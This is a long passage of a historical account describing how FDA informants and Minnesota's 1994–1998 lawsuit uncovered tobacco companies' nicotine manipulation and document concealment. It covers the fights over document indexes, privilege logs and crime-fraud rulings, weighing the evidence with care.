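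An FDA laboratory in St. Louis found that the lightest cigarettes in Philip Morris's Merit brand had the highest concentration of nicotine. The tobacco was 1.46 percent nicotine in regular Merits, 1.67 percent in lights and 1.99 percent in ultra-lights. The nicotine content also varied so little between cigarettes that it met the standard for medicines.

When FDA officials visited the Philip Morris plant in Richmond, the company said that its cigarettes always had 15 times as much tar as nicotine. That evening the officials checked the published figures and found a light brand with a ratio closer to 10 to 1. They asked for the formulas the next day, and the company conceded that the ratio could change. The manufacturers later confirmed in a joint submission that blending different leaves was one of their main ways of controlling nicotine, so the agency did not need an informant to establish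 that they controlled it.

The companies' intent was harder to establish. Kessler says the evidence became substantially stronger in May 1994, when he read company documents from the 1960s that called nicotine an addictive drug. One of these was the Yeaman memo, which came from Williams's papers. Because it contained a general counsel's own words, it was more persuasive evidence of intent than any former employee's recollection could have been.

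### Telling investigators what to look for

Kessler says the informants showed the agency where to look, what to ask, and who else might talk. Some were so frightened of the companies that he knew them only by code names.

Wigand is the best example. He ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company fired him in March 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, so he took a legal risk by talking to the agency at all.

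Wigand advised the FDA to search for patents on high-nicotine tobacco developed through both ordinary breeding and genetic engineering. An agency librarian found one in Brazil, written in Portuguese and held by Brown & Williamson. It described a plant named Y-1 whose leaves were about 6 percent nicotine by weight, significantly more than other varieties. The patent was public, but few people outside the company had any reason to look for it.

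In May 1994 the FDA asked Brown & Williamson whether it had bred tobacco to control nicotine levels. The company's representatives said no. J. Kendrick Wells, who had written the "deadwood" memo about clearing out research reports, added that the company might have given some money for university studies. In June the FDA confronted the company with evidence that Y-1 tobacco had been grown in Brazil and imported into the United States, and the company admitted the breeding program. It had between 3.5 and 4 million pounds of Y-1 in stock and had used it in about five varieties of American cigarettes.

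This was new to the public, and it showed that a company had given a regulator a false answer. A 1985 Brown & Williamson memo later supported the finding. It reported that test cigarettes made with high-nicotine tobacco had 25 to 30 percent less tar per unit of nicotine than comparable Merit cigarettes. Kessler does not recall the company giving the FDA this memo.

A tip was less useful to an investigator who had no power to demand the documents. In June 1994 Waxman asked Philip Morris for its documents on nicotine manipulation. A year later he complained to the House that the company had refused, with minor exceptions (Congressional Record, 1995). Congress had apparently ended its investigation by then, so he could not call company witnesses before a committee either.

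### Decoding the files

Some company documents made little sense to outsiders. In February 1991 Brown & Williamson produced a handbook for its tobacco blenders titled *Root Technology*. Kessler thinks it was Wigand who told the FDA that "root technology" was code for the use of ammonia. Ammonia makes smoke less acidic, so more of the nicotine is in a "free" form, which smokers absorb faster. The handbook linked free nicotine to greater "impact" and satisfaction.

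The companies denied that their processing affected free nicotine in smoke, but their files contradict this. Ciresi and colleagues quote a 1989 Brown & Williamson document stating that every American manufacturer except Liggett used ammonia technology in some products. On June 23, 1994, two days after Kessler's second testimony to Congress, a Philip Morris scientist drafted a report on his own experiments. He wrote that making tobacco less acidic changed "the form, not the amount" of nicotine, and that this increased its measured effect on the brain.

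DeNoble and Mele helped in the same way with Philip Morris. Kessler had seen the company's patents for nicotine-like molecules but did not understand why a cigarette maker would want them. They explained that the company had been looking for a nicotine substitute that would not harm the heart. The company insisted that the substitute still act on the brain, which it would have had little reason to do if nicotine had been in cigarettes only for its taste, as the industry said.

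DeNoble could also explain a line in the notes of a June 1982 meeting: "Data for A + N predict sales at 96% accuracy". N stood for nicotine and A for acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, which staff at first had to call E-44. DeNoble's laboratory had found that rats pressed a lever more often for the two together than for either alone. A colleague, Frank Ryan, had then compared the amounts of both substances in cigarettes on the market with each brand's sales.

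DeNoble explained what the accuracy figure meant but remembered only that it was above 80 percent. The exact figure comes from the notes. DeNoble did not know whether Philip Morris had ever used the finding to design a cigarette, and a correlation with sales does not show that it had.

Sometimes the only evidence of an experiment's result is what a scientist remembers. According to a laboratory report from August 1981, DeNoble's group was testing whether rats would press a lever for one of the nicotine substitutes. DeNoble recalls that the rats did, as they had for nicotine itself, but he has not found the result in any of his old reports.

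### The statements of March 1996

Farone directed applied research at Philip Morris until 1984. In December 1993 an FDA investigator who was calling former employees reached him in California. The agency gave him the code name "Philip", and over several months he taught its staff how manufacturers make cigarettes. Mitch Zeller, who headed the inquiry, called the lessons "Cigarettes 101" in an interview with Schwartz.

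Farone thought he was telling Kessler only what anyone could find in published literature. This was probably true of the chemistry, but he also explained what the companies were trying to achieve. He said that by the early 1980s they had established that smokers needed a minimum level of nicotine, and that they designed cigarettes to deliver it while reducing the tar.

On March 18, 1996, the FDA published statements by Farone, Uydess and Rivers. *Phillip Morris* (Neel, 1996) reported that the agency believed the statements supported its case that companies manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. Uydess, who was a research scientist at Philip Morris for 11 years before leaving in 1989, said the company "routinely targeted and adjusted" nicotine levels, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Tobacco Execs*. He described a machine that gave smokers precise amounts of nicotine while other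 equipment recorded the effect on their brains. He also described an "inner company" that appeared to run studies outside the normal channels.

Uydess explained that people at Philip Morris used "impact", the word in Brown & Williamson's handbook, to mean nicotine's effect on a smoker's body. Without that explanation, a reader could take "impact" to mean a strong taste, which would fit the companies' claim that nicotine was there for taste.

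The industry had already told the FDA how manufacturers controlled nicotine. The statements put former insiders at Philip Morris, the largest company, on record about why it did so. They also contradicted William Campbell, then the head of Philip Morris USA, who had told Congress in 1994 that his company did not manipulate nicotine. Philip Morris said it could not comment on Uydess's statement because it had not had a chance to read it. The company's shares fell by more than $5 by midday.

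In his statement, Farone also said he thought that keeping nicotine up while cutting tar was a good idea, because smokers would get the drug they wanted with fewer of the substances that cause disease. On this view, the companies showed bad faith by denying that they controlled nicotine, not by controlling it. This distinction did not affect the FDA's legal case, which depended only on whether the companies intended nicotine to work as a drug.

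In *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (August 1996), the FDA formally concluded that they did. It issued rules to limit the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant to give the FDA authority over cigarettes. According to Kessler, none of the justices disputed the agency's factual findings. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009.

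### Attacks on the witnesses

Dan Webb, a lawyer for Philip Morris, called Farone "a typical whistle-blower" with "a motive to fabricate". Farone did have reasons to resent the company. In late 1983 his boss announced that Farone would succeed him as head of research, but six months later the company told him he would not get the job. He thought this was because his wife, who also worked there, had filed a sex discrimination complaint, and he told the company he was prepared to file one of his own. Within a week it fired him for an "attitude of insubordination".

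Brown & Williamson hired investigators to compile a 500-page file on Wigand and gave it to reporters, who found many of its allegations unsupported or trivial. DeNoble had been in a dispute with a later employer, DuPont Merck. By his account, the company blamed his dismissal on a statistical error in work he had not done, and dropped that explanation after he sued.

A witness with a grudge may still be right, but the grudge is a good reason to check what the witness says. Kessler says he did not consider any informant reliable until the agency could corroborate what that person had said, and that he knew of no false information from any of the five he discusses: DeNoble, Mele, Wigand, Farone and Uydess. He had relied partly on their help to build his agency's case, so company documents are a better test of their claims than his opinion is.

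The company's files support DeNoble's testimony. His laboratory's annual report for 1983 describes the lever-pressing experiments, and Charles confirmed in a memo that year that the company restricted reports of DeNoble's work to senior managers. The files also contain the findings that were less helpful to the case against nicotine, and DeNoble included those in his sworn account. There is less support for Uydess's account. Kessler says only that Uydess's statements were consistent with what the agency had learned from other sources, without saying which parts those sources confirmed.

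Farone's most serious allegation concerned research that Philip Morris kept abroad. According to Schwartz, most of the biological tests Farone requested took place at a European laboratory the company owned. Farone testified in Washington state's suit that he never saw most of the results. Thomas Osdene, who ran biological research, usually gave them to him aloud. When Farone once asked for the page Osdene was reading from, Osdene replied that he had to destroy it "because it's not supposed to be here".

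A privileged document that Minnesota later obtained describes a similar arrangement at INBIFO, the company's laboratory in Cologne. INBIFO sent its final reports to Richmond for review, got them back, and kept the supporting data in Germany. This fits Farone's description of a company that avoided keeping such research in its American files, but it does not show whether Osdene destroyed the page.

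## How Minnesota obtained 35 million pages

Minnesota obtained the papers about the Cologne laboratory through a lawsuit it filed in August 1994 against the main American cigarette companies, BAT, and two of the industry's joint organizations. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, a nonprofit health insurer, sued alongside the state. By the time the case settled in May 1998, the two plaintiffs had forced the defendants to produce about 35 million pages.

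The fullest accounts of this fight come from the lawyers who won it, Michael Ciresi, Roberta Walburn and their colleagues at a Minneapolis firm. Court orders confirm many of the dates and outcomes. The companies' side appears mainly in their legal arguments and remarks to reporters.

### Suing over medical bills

Earlier suits had failed largely because jurors believed that smokers had chosen to smoke, according to *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (Carrier, 2021). States had made no such choice, but they paid for the medical care of many smokers who fell ill. Mississippi and Minnesota were the first states to sue for these costs, both in 1994. Blue Cross was the first private insurer to do so, and *Only health plan to sue tobacco hopes to recoup costs* (McCallum, 1998) reported that it was still the only one in January 1998.

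Cigarettes were legal and carried warnings, so the lawyers aimed the suit at the companies' conduct instead of the product. It accused them of conspiring to suppress research on the harms of smoking and of manipulating nicotine to addict smokers. *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc* (Gardebring, 1996) lists the suit's nine claims. Four concerned deceptive or unfair trade practices, two came under antitrust law, and two sought repayment of the companies' unjust gains. The last alleged that the companies had broken a duty they took on in the 1950s by promising to help protect public health. Ciresi said in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Mike Ciresi* (2024) that the antitrust claims partly concerned the companies' failure to develop a less harmful cigarette when they knew how.

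The companies replied that Blue Cross was only an insurer and should sue, if at all, by taking over the claims of individual smokers. That would have let the companies use any defense they had against the smoker, including that the smoker had accepted the risk. They also argued that Blue Cross had lost nothing, because it had raised premiums to cover its higher costs.

In July 1996 the Minnesota Supreme Court decided whether Blue Cross could sue the tobacco companies, and ruled for the companies on only one claim. The state's own right to sue was not part of the appeal. Justice Gardebring, who wrote the opinion, rejected the claim based on the companies' promises in the 1950s because Blue Cross's losses came from its members' illnesses and were too remote. She relied on a 1934 case in which an employer could not recover higher insurance premiums from the person who had negligently killed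 one of its workers. The claims under the antitrust and consumer laws survived because those laws covered more kinds of injury. The antitrust law, for example, let anyone injured "directly or indirectly" sue for triple damages. The companies also argued that Blue Cross had passed its costs on through higher premiums, but this failed because courts treat the loss as complete once someone has paid an inflated bill.

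In a later case brought by other health plans, the court held that the plans did not have to show that each smoker had relied on the companies' statements. Casemine's *Expanded Standing and Causation in Misrepresentation Claims* explains that they still had to show a causal link between the deception and their costs. Ciresi and Walburn could not have counted on this ruling, which came after Minnesota's suit had ended. But it shows why consumer law suited a case built on company files, since the law focused on what the companies had done rather than what each smoker had believed.

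### Why Minnesota put documents first

Ciresi and Walburn began thinking about suing the industry around 1989. Over the next five years, Walburn read court papers from earlier tobacco cases and compared the laws of all 50 states. In the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023), she recalled that smokers' lawyers would request documents, the two sides would argue over them, and then "the trail would just end".

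She also visited Marc Edell, the New Jersey lawyer who had obtained the *Cipollone* documents. He had read them at the offices of the companies' lawyers, who brought in about four boxes at a time and took them away. He could not keep track of what he had seen, and advised her to get a document depository, a warehouse run by a third party. In July 1995 Kenneth Fitzpatrick, the state judge in charge of the case, ordered the parties to set one up near the Minneapolis airport. BAT's papers went to a second depository in Guildford, England.

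Ciresi's firm took the case on a contingent fee, as the New Jersey firms had. He estimated that the firm put more than $33 million of time and expenses at risk, about five times what the New Jersey firms had spent on their eight cases. Some partners left because they feared the suit would bankrupt the firm. But Minnesota's lawyers calculated the damages at about $2 billion, which was enough to justify the kind of expense that had defeated the New Jersey firms.

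Many lawyers thought the documents from New Jersey and from Merrell Williams were enough. The companies first offered Minnesota only what they had already produced elsewhere. Richard Scruggs and Mike Moore, who had taken Williams's papers to Washington and were now suing for Mississippi, flew to St. Paul to urge a settlement. Walburn says they mocked the search for documents as a waste of time. She is describing rivals, but Ciresi and colleagues also report that the conventional wisdom was to accept the companies' offer.

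### Objections to words

In their first requests, Minnesota's lawyers asked for about a hundred categories of documents, on subjects such as cancer, addiction and document destruction. Walburn says they received only objections. The companies' lawyers said they did not know what many of the terms meant, including "smoking and health", "addictive", "safer cigarettes" and "document destruction policies".

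In its written response of August 1995, Brown & Williamson objected that the definition of "smoking and health" was vague and too broad, because it covered any effect of nicotine, even one unrelated to health. Lawyers often object to a request's breadth, and this complaint had some substance, but it did not justify withholding documents that plainly fell within the definition. It is also hard to believe that the company was puzzled by "addictive", a word its own general counsel had used about nicotine in 1963.

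The rules required the two sides to meet and try to settle each dispute before going to the judge. Walburn and a colleague, Susan Richard Nelson, faced two or three dozen company lawyers at these meetings. More than 35 law firms represented the industry in Minnesota alone, and Philip Morris said in court that it was spending $1.2 million a week on tobacco litigation. Minnesota's lawyers could have brought a hundred complaints to each monthly hearing, but they tried to choose the ten most important.

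Walburn found Fitzpatrick frustratingly cautious for the first two or three years, and thought he gave the companies every benefit of the doubt. But in March 1998, during the trial, the companies asked him to step down or declare a mistrial, arguing that his bias had destroyed their right to a fair trial, as Stawicki (1998) reported in *Tobacco trial*. The industry had got Sarokin removed from *Haines*, but Fitzpatrick was still presiding when the Minnesota case settled.

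### The fight for the companies' indexes

Minnesota's lawyers suspected that the companies had already indexed their own files, because the industry had faced lawsuits for forty years and could pay for as many lawyers as it wanted. Williams's case also supported this, since his job had been to review and classify Brown & Williamson's documents. The leak therefore helped Minnesota regardless of what the 4,000 pages contained.

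In March 1995 Fitzpatrick ordered each side to produce any existing index of its documents. The companies said they had none. Walburn called Philip Morris's lead lawyer every week, and he told her she sounded like a broken record. At a meeting a couple of months later, one of the companies' lawyers smirked and told her they had databases, not indexes.

That July, Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to produce any index they had prepared earlier, or to let him inspect it in private if they thought it privileged. The companies now argued that the indexes were work product, because outside lawyers had begun compiling them in the mid-1980s to defend smokers' suits. According to Walburn, they also said the indexes were too large to give even to the judge. At a hearing in September, Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its indexes. Walburn's 2023 interview and the article by Ciresi and colleagues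 both give this figure. The $90 billion in her speech published in 1999 was a slip.

Fitzpatrick accepted that the lawyers had prepared the indexes for litigation and that their comments on which papers might hurt a client were protected as work product. He examined samples and separated the comments from the facts. On November 1, 1995, he ordered the companies to produce only basic details of each document, such as its number, date, author, recipients, type and exact title. They could remove descriptions of its subject and any title or author that a lawyer had inferred.

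An opponent might infer a lawyer's strategy from a list of a few selected documents, but could learn very little from a list of millions. In an earlier case against Shell, a court found it highly unlikely that the company could work out its opponents' theory from knowing which 65,000 of 660,000 documents they had copied.

Minnesota still had to show that it needed the indexes and could not reasonably create its own. Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers working twelve hours a day, five days a week, and spending one minute on each page, would need nine years to index the nine million pages that the parties then expected. The calculation actually comes to more than nine and a half years. At the same rate, the 35 million pages that the companies eventually produced would have taken about 37 years.

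The companies appealed to the Minnesota Court of Appeals, the Minnesota Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court, and lost each time. They handed over the indexes in 1996, after a sixteen-month dispute and eight orders from Fitzpatrick.

The depository had been very difficult to use without the indexes. The companies had sent the papers in no particular order, often without attachments, and mixed in thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. With the indexes, Minnesota's lawyers could search for everything a particular scientist had written or received, or everything from the weeks around an important meeting. They then used what they found to write more precise requests, and used the indexes to identify documents the companies were withholding as privileged.

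Minnesota's lawyers also learned the companies' vocabulary from the indexes. They had found little about marketing to children until they saw that the companies wrote about "young adults". Richard Hurt, a Mayo Clinic addiction specialist who testified for the state, gives an example in *The Influence of the Minnesota Tobacco Trial on the Healthcare Community* (1999). A marketing plan that managers presented to Reynolds's board in 1974 defined the "young adult market" as people aged 14 to 24. The FDA had needed former employees to explain words such as "impact", but Minnesota's lawyers could work out the companies' terms from the indexes.

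### Files held by affiliates

Well into discovery, Minnesota's lawyers learned that Philip Morris had not searched the files of its foreign affiliates, including INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne. The company argued that it had no duty to produce some documents because they were held by separate corporations that Minnesota had not sued.

This argument had some legal basis. Whether a company controls an affiliate's papers depends on the facts, and some courts had asked whether the company had a legal right to them. But in 1996 the highest court in Massachusetts had rejected that test in a case against Honda. It held that a company generally has to produce the documents of other companies in its corporate family if they are all under complete common ownership. Otherwise, a company could hide any sensitive paper by filing it with a subsidiary.

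Philip Morris's own records weakened its position further. One described INBIFO and a related research center as an integral part of the company's research and development. The research department in Richmond, Virginia, was responsible for 80 percent of INBIFO's budget. A senior officer had called Cologne a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Robert Seligman, the head of research, wrote that the company had "gone to great pains" to eliminate written contact with the laboratory.

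On March 25, 1997, Fitzpatrick ordered Philip Morris to produce the affiliates' documents. He cited the Honda case and called the company's failure to search their files "an egregious attempt to hide information".

### Sanctions against American Tobacco

A similar dispute with American Tobacco ended less successfully. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered the company to produce papers held by its predecessor, its former affiliates and its national law firm, and in June he threatened sanctions if it continued to refuse. Appeals took up most of the rest of the year. On December 30 he struck out its claims of privilege over certain documents and ordered American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, which had merged with it, to pay $100,000.

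American Tobacco never fully complied, according to Ciresi and colleagues. On May 6, 1998, as the trial was ending, Fitzpatrick told the jurors that the two companies had violated his order. He said the jury could assume that the missing information about smoking and health research would have been unfavorable to the companies. The case settled two days later, so the jury never used the instruction. Fitzpatrick then fined the companies another $400,000.

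The two fines totaled $500,000, about what Philip Morris alone spent on tobacco litigation in three days. A company with seriously damaging documents might well prefer to pay a fine rather than hand them over. The jury instruction was a greater threat, because it could have affected a verdict worth billions. But even if the jury had followed it, nobody outside the companies would have learned what the missing papers contained.

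### What the companies produced

| Company | Pages produced before Minnesota's suit | Pages produced in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | over 4 million |
| Philip Morris | about 140,000 | over 6 million |
| BAT Group | none | several million |
| All defendants | 1.7 million or "several million" | about 35 million |

The figures come from Ciresi and colleagues, except for the 1.7 million, which is Walburn's. Hurt puts the new total lower, at more than 33 million. The companies listed by name account for perhaps half or less of the 35 million pages. Reynolds, Lorillard, American Tobacco, Liggett and the industry's joint organizations must have produced the rest, but the lawyers give no breakdown.

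About six lawyers went to the Minneapolis depository almost every day for several years. Nearly all were partners, although law firms usually give such work to junior staff. On Friday afternoons each paid a dollar to argue that they had found the document of the week, and the money bought beer afterwards. Walburn thought these arguments kept the team focused on what it had to prove at trial.

Walburn's team copied only one to two percent of the pages in Minneapolis, which still came to several hundred thousand, compared with Williams's 4,000. Lawyers for the other states asked for copies of this "Minnesota select set" instead of searching for themselves. But the team had chosen the pages as possible trial exhibits, so it could easily have left out papers that mattered to a historian or a doctor.

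### The 1958 visit to North America

Minnesota's lawyers found the three British scientists' 1958 report in BAT's files in England. The scientists, at least one of them from BAT, had visited laboratories, universities and tobacco companies, partly to find out how far people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer.

The scientists had defined causation as any chain of events that led to lung cancer and in which smoking was "an indispensable link". Of the people they met, only H.S.N. Greene, a doctor at Yale with no formal connection to a tobacco company, did not believe that smoking caused lung cancer in this sense. The scientists added that some doubt remained about what share of lung cancer deaths smoking caused.

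Williams's papers had already shown that in 1962 BAT's research director wanted to treat the link as proven. The report was four years older and covered rival companies about which the leaked papers had revealed little, so Walburn considered it one of the ten best documents in the case. It showed that Philip Morris's people had accepted the link forty years before the company's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, told the Minnesota jury that he did not know whether smoking caused disease.

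But the report is the visitors' summary of what other people told them, not an admission by any American company. It is also less comprehensive than Walburn suggests when she says they met virtually every tobacco company in the United States. Ciresi and colleagues and Carrier name three companies: American Tobacco, Liggett & Myers and Philip Morris. The visitors also met representatives of the industry's joint research body. The report is therefore good evidence of what people at those companies believed, but weaker evidence about Reynolds.

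### "Ship all documents to Cologne"

Another find was a handwritten, undated list from the files of Thomas Osdene, the former research director at Philip Morris. It begins "Ship all documents to Cologne" and continues "Keep in Cologne". Telephone calls and telexes were acceptable, with the note "these will be destroyed". Important letters were to go to Osdene's home, where he would "act on them and destroy" them.

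William Farone's story about the page that Osdene had to destroy was his memory of a conversation. The list, in Osdene's own handwriting, gave a similar account and described a general arrangement for keeping papers out of the United States. No insider had supplied anything so explicit about how the company hid its research.

The list records a plan but does not show whether anyone carried it out or what the documents contained. Osdene could have answered both questions, but when Minnesota's lawyers questioned him under oath in June 1997, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Bible had apparently urged him to tell the truth. Hurt thinks the obvious inference is that Osdene did what he wrote, but a witness can refuse to answer for many reasons, so his silence adds little evidence beyond the list. Discovery produced the instruction to destroy papers but could not recover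 any he had already destroyed.

### Reynolds's study of Marlboro

In the early 1970s, Marlboro was about to overtake Reynolds's Winston as the best-selling cigarette in America. Reynolds's scientists took Marlboros apart to find out why. In a study marked "Secret", they concluded that Philip Morris had added ammonia to the tobacco and so increased the free, fast-absorbed nicotine in the smoke. They judged the change "deliberate and controlled" and described a cigarette as "a system for delivery of nicotine".

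Hurt calls the industry's effort to change the chemical form of nicotine perhaps the most surprising discovery in the documents, and says that little was known about it outside the industry. The FDA knew something about it from Brown & Williamson's 1991 handbook on "root technology" and probably from Jeffrey Wigand. The Reynolds study showed that the practice was at least eighteen years older than the handbook and gave a commercial reason for it. It also contradicted Bible's testimony to the jury that the industry did not manipulate nicotine.

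But the study was a competitor's analysis, so Reynolds's scientists could only infer what Philip Morris intended. They also could not show how much of Marlboro's success came from its chemistry rather than its advertising.

Dan Donahue, a senior lawyer at Reynolds, dismissed the whole collection in 1998. He said that every industry had "people who write down dumb things", and that the public should look at what companies had done instead. His objection is fair for a single careless memo, and perhaps for Osdene's list, but it is much less convincing for a formal scientific study or a plan presented to the board. According to Walburn, Reynolds also acted on the Marlboro study by starting its own research program to copy the cigarette.

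## How the court overcame claims of lawyer-client secrecy

The 35 million pages did not include documents that the companies withheld as privileged. In May 1997 there were about 150,000 of these, or 600,000 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The number of documents later passed 230,000. Minnesota's lawyers could not read them but had to show that the companies had no right to withhold them.

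### Evidence from the privilege logs

A company that withholds a document as privileged must list it in a privilege log. Judge Fitzpatrick had ordered in March 1995 that each entry give the document's date, author, recipients, type and subject. But many entries were almost useless. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only with phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues". For hundreds of documents, Brown & Williamson wrote only that they reflected legal advice or a request for it.

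In the fall of 1996, Minnesota argued that companies with such poor logs had given up their privilege. Fitzpatrick did not rule that they had, but he warned them to provide more information. Ciresi and colleagues say the companies ignored the warning.

The logs were still useful when taken together. Minnesota's lawyers worked out that Reynolds was claiming privilege for more than 19,000 documents about research on smoking and health, about 40 percent of its total. Philip Morris had listed more than 5,000 documents that its top scientists had written or received. American Tobacco had listed its researchers' work on lung disease and heart disease.

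Minnesota argued that a company could not make a laboratory report privileged by sending a copy to a lawyer. The companies replied that some of their scientists had been working as consultants to the lawyers. Reynolds made this claim about Frank Colby, who had written more than 2,500 of the withheld reports. Minnesota's lawyers asked him under oath whether he had done these analyses for the whole company. He replied that the work "was channeled through the lawyers". This does not quite answer the question, but it sounds more like he was describing how the work was passed along than a client's request for legal help.

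### Liggett changes sides

In the spring of 1997 Minnesota settled with Liggett, by far the smallest cigarette maker in the case. As part of the deal, Liggett gave up all its claims of privilege. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 Liggett documents. They said the documents were part of a joint defense, in which the companies' lawyers had shared papers while fighting the same lawsuits, and that no company could give up the secrecy alone.

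Liggett had little to lose. It had about 1.5 percent of the American market, and its debts exceeded its assets by about $150 million, the Associated Press reported in February 1998. Its settlements with Minnesota and several other states entitled them to a quarter of its pretax income, but it was barely breaking even. Bennett LeBow, who controlled the company, testified that it might end up paying them nothing, so its documents were probably worth more to Minnesota than its money.

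Liggett's disclosure falls between a leak and a court order. Liggett agreed to it, but only to end a lawsuit. The other companies did not agree, and many of the papers recorded what their lawyers had said at joint meetings. To them, Liggett was much like an employee who leaks documents. But Liggett's papers had to go through the court, whereas Merrell Williams had put his beyond any judge's control.

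Fitzpatrick had appointed Mark Gehan as special master, an official who examines part of a case and makes recommendations to the judge. In *Report of Special Master*, Gehan agreed with the other companies that Liggett could not waive the joint privilege alone. Liggett's change of sides therefore did not release the disputed documents, so Minnesota still had to show either that they had never been privileged or that the crime-fraud exception applied.

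### The evidence of fraud

The argument in *Haines* had centered on the special projects that lawyers helped choose. Fewer than 10 percent of the documents withheld in Minnesota directly involved those projects or the Council for Tobacco Research, so the state needed a broader theory. It argued that the companies had promised the public honest research, broken that promise for decades, and used their lawyers to hide what they knew.

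The companies made the promise in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a newspaper advertisement from January 1954. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

Minnesota's lawyers contrasted this with documents that the companies had already produced through ordinary discovery. In 1970 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, wrote to the company's president, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegations" that smoking causes disease. In 1974 Lorillard's research director wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation, not to meet specific scientific goals. A handwritten note, apparently by Addison Yeaman, then the Council's chairman, called the Council the "best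 and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

Other documents described the lawyers' influence. British scientists who visited the American companies in 1964 reported that lawyers were "the most powerful group in the smoking and health situation". In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who later mentioned the special projects at the *Cipollone* trial, suggested renaming his organization the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". According to one document covered by Liggett's waiver, if the Council's scientific director did not like a proposed special project, "it became a lawyers' special project". The companies claimed privilege for such research.

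There was also evidence that the companies had agreed not to look for harm. In 1967 Reynolds opened an animal laboratory, nicknamed the "mouse house", where early results showed emphysema in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 Reynolds abruptly closed the laboratory and fired 26 scientists, later citing business reasons. A BAT scientist wrote at the time that the heads of the American companies had a "tacit agreement" not to do such research in-house, and that Reynolds had closed the laboratory after Philip Morris's president complained. He was an outsider describing a conversation between two rivals, but his account became more credible in May 1997, when Wakeham confirmed under oath that there had been an understanding not to study links between smoking and disease in-house.

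### The order of May 9, 1997

In his order, Fitzpatrick found that Minnesota had made a preliminary case of crime or fraud. He cited evidence that the companies had intentionally denied or minimized known risks and had used lawyers and claims of privilege to suppress information about health. He said he was not deciding whether a crime or fraud had actually taken place.

Fitzpatrick also concluded that, even without fraud, a company could not use privilege to escape its duty to study its product's hazards and warn customers about them. Manufacturers have this duty whether or not anyone is suing. He thought the companies should not be free to advertise favorable research while keeping unfavorable research secret.

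In 1997, judges in Florida, Texas and Washington state also found evidence that the companies had misused their lawyers. But courts elsewhere released only a few documents, while Fitzpatrick had to decide what to do with 150,000.

### Judging documents by category

Fitzpatrick calculated that if Gehan spent five minutes on each document, he would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. At that pace, reviewing the 230,000 documents that the companies eventually withheld would take about 19,000 hours.

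The companies proposed that Gehan start with about twenty documents. A Brown & Williamson lawyer asked what to do with the rest and answered only, "As they say in the trade, we'll see." Fitzpatrick decided instead to sort the documents into categories and have Gehan read samples. He asked both sides to suggest categories. The companies refused, so he adopted Minnesota's twelve, one of which had three parts.

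Gehan tried the method on the Liggett documents first. He held three days of hearings in July 1997 and let the companies present evidence without Minnesota's lawyers in the room. They called one witness, who discussed two documents. Gehan ruled that September on all the categories, including these:

| Category of Liggett documents | Number Gehan read | His ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that other courts had found not privileged | all 292 | release |
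| No lawyer named as author or recipient | 6 of 122 | privileged |
| Scientific research | 8 of 187 | release |
| Communications among lawyers | 42 | privileged |
| Special projects | 27 | release |
| Public statements | 4 | release |
| Children and young people | 3 | release |

He set a higher standard than the preliminary one, asking whether fraud was more likely than not. But he did not require proof that anyone had relied on the companies' statements, partly because Minnesota's consumer law did not require it. He concluded that lawyers had controlled the special projects and chosen them to help the industry. He also thought the companies' failure to do significant research of their own was probably not a coincidence.

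Gehan decided that the companies had rebutted the claim that the Council's ordinary grant program was a sham. The Council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 outside scientists, three of whom won Nobel Prizes. Surgeon General's reports had cited more than 250 of their articles, and some of the grantees had linked smoking to disease. Gehan found no evidence that the Council had stopped any of them from publishing. He left it to the trial to settle whether the program's research was enough to meet the companies' duty to the public.

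He recommended releasing 834 Liggett documents. Ciresi and colleagues call this approximately thirty percent of the total, but they give the total as about 2,400 in one place and about 2,000 in others, so the share was between 35 and 42 percent.

Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation in December 1997. He suggested that the companies might have claimed privilege for harmless papers to create "more of a 'haystack' in which to hide their 'needles'". At almost the same time, the companies gave the Liggett documents to Congressman Thomas Bliley, who had subpoenaed them. He put most of the documents on the internet.

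### The other companies' documents

That fall, Gehan turned to the remaining documents. The companies submitted more than a thousand pages of argument and fifty boxes of supporting material, but called no witnesses in four days of hearings. When Minnesota offered further evidence about nicotine, Philip Morris's lawyer complained that the state was using a "guerilla strategy".

Gehan told the companies in advance which documents he had picked at random, and they then dropped their privilege claims for many of these. He kept the documents in the sample because removing them would have made the remaining claims look stronger than they were. The withdrawals suggest that the companies had claimed privilege too freely, though they may have been reading some of the documents carefully for the first time.

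On February 10, 1998, several weeks into the trial, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly 17 percent of the total. They came from four categories: documents that other courts had released or Minnesota had specifically selected, scientific research, special projects, and public statements. He upheld the companies' claims in the other ten categories, including the one on children, where he had ruled against them in the Liggett round. Roberta Walburn told Fitzpatrick that the 39,000 documents were "overwhelmingly" about scientific research, according to the Associated Press' *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents*. Fitzpatrick ordered their release on March 7.

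### The due-process objection

The companies argued that they had a constitutional right to a ruling on each document. A lawyer for Reynolds told the Associated Press that it was not accepted procedure to take away a client's privilege without looking at the documents.

Fitzpatrick answered that due process meant notice and a meaningful chance to be heard, and that the trial could not begin "until the next millennium" if someone had to examine every document. A federal court in Kansas had set some precedent for this by ruling on privileged documents in batches in litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

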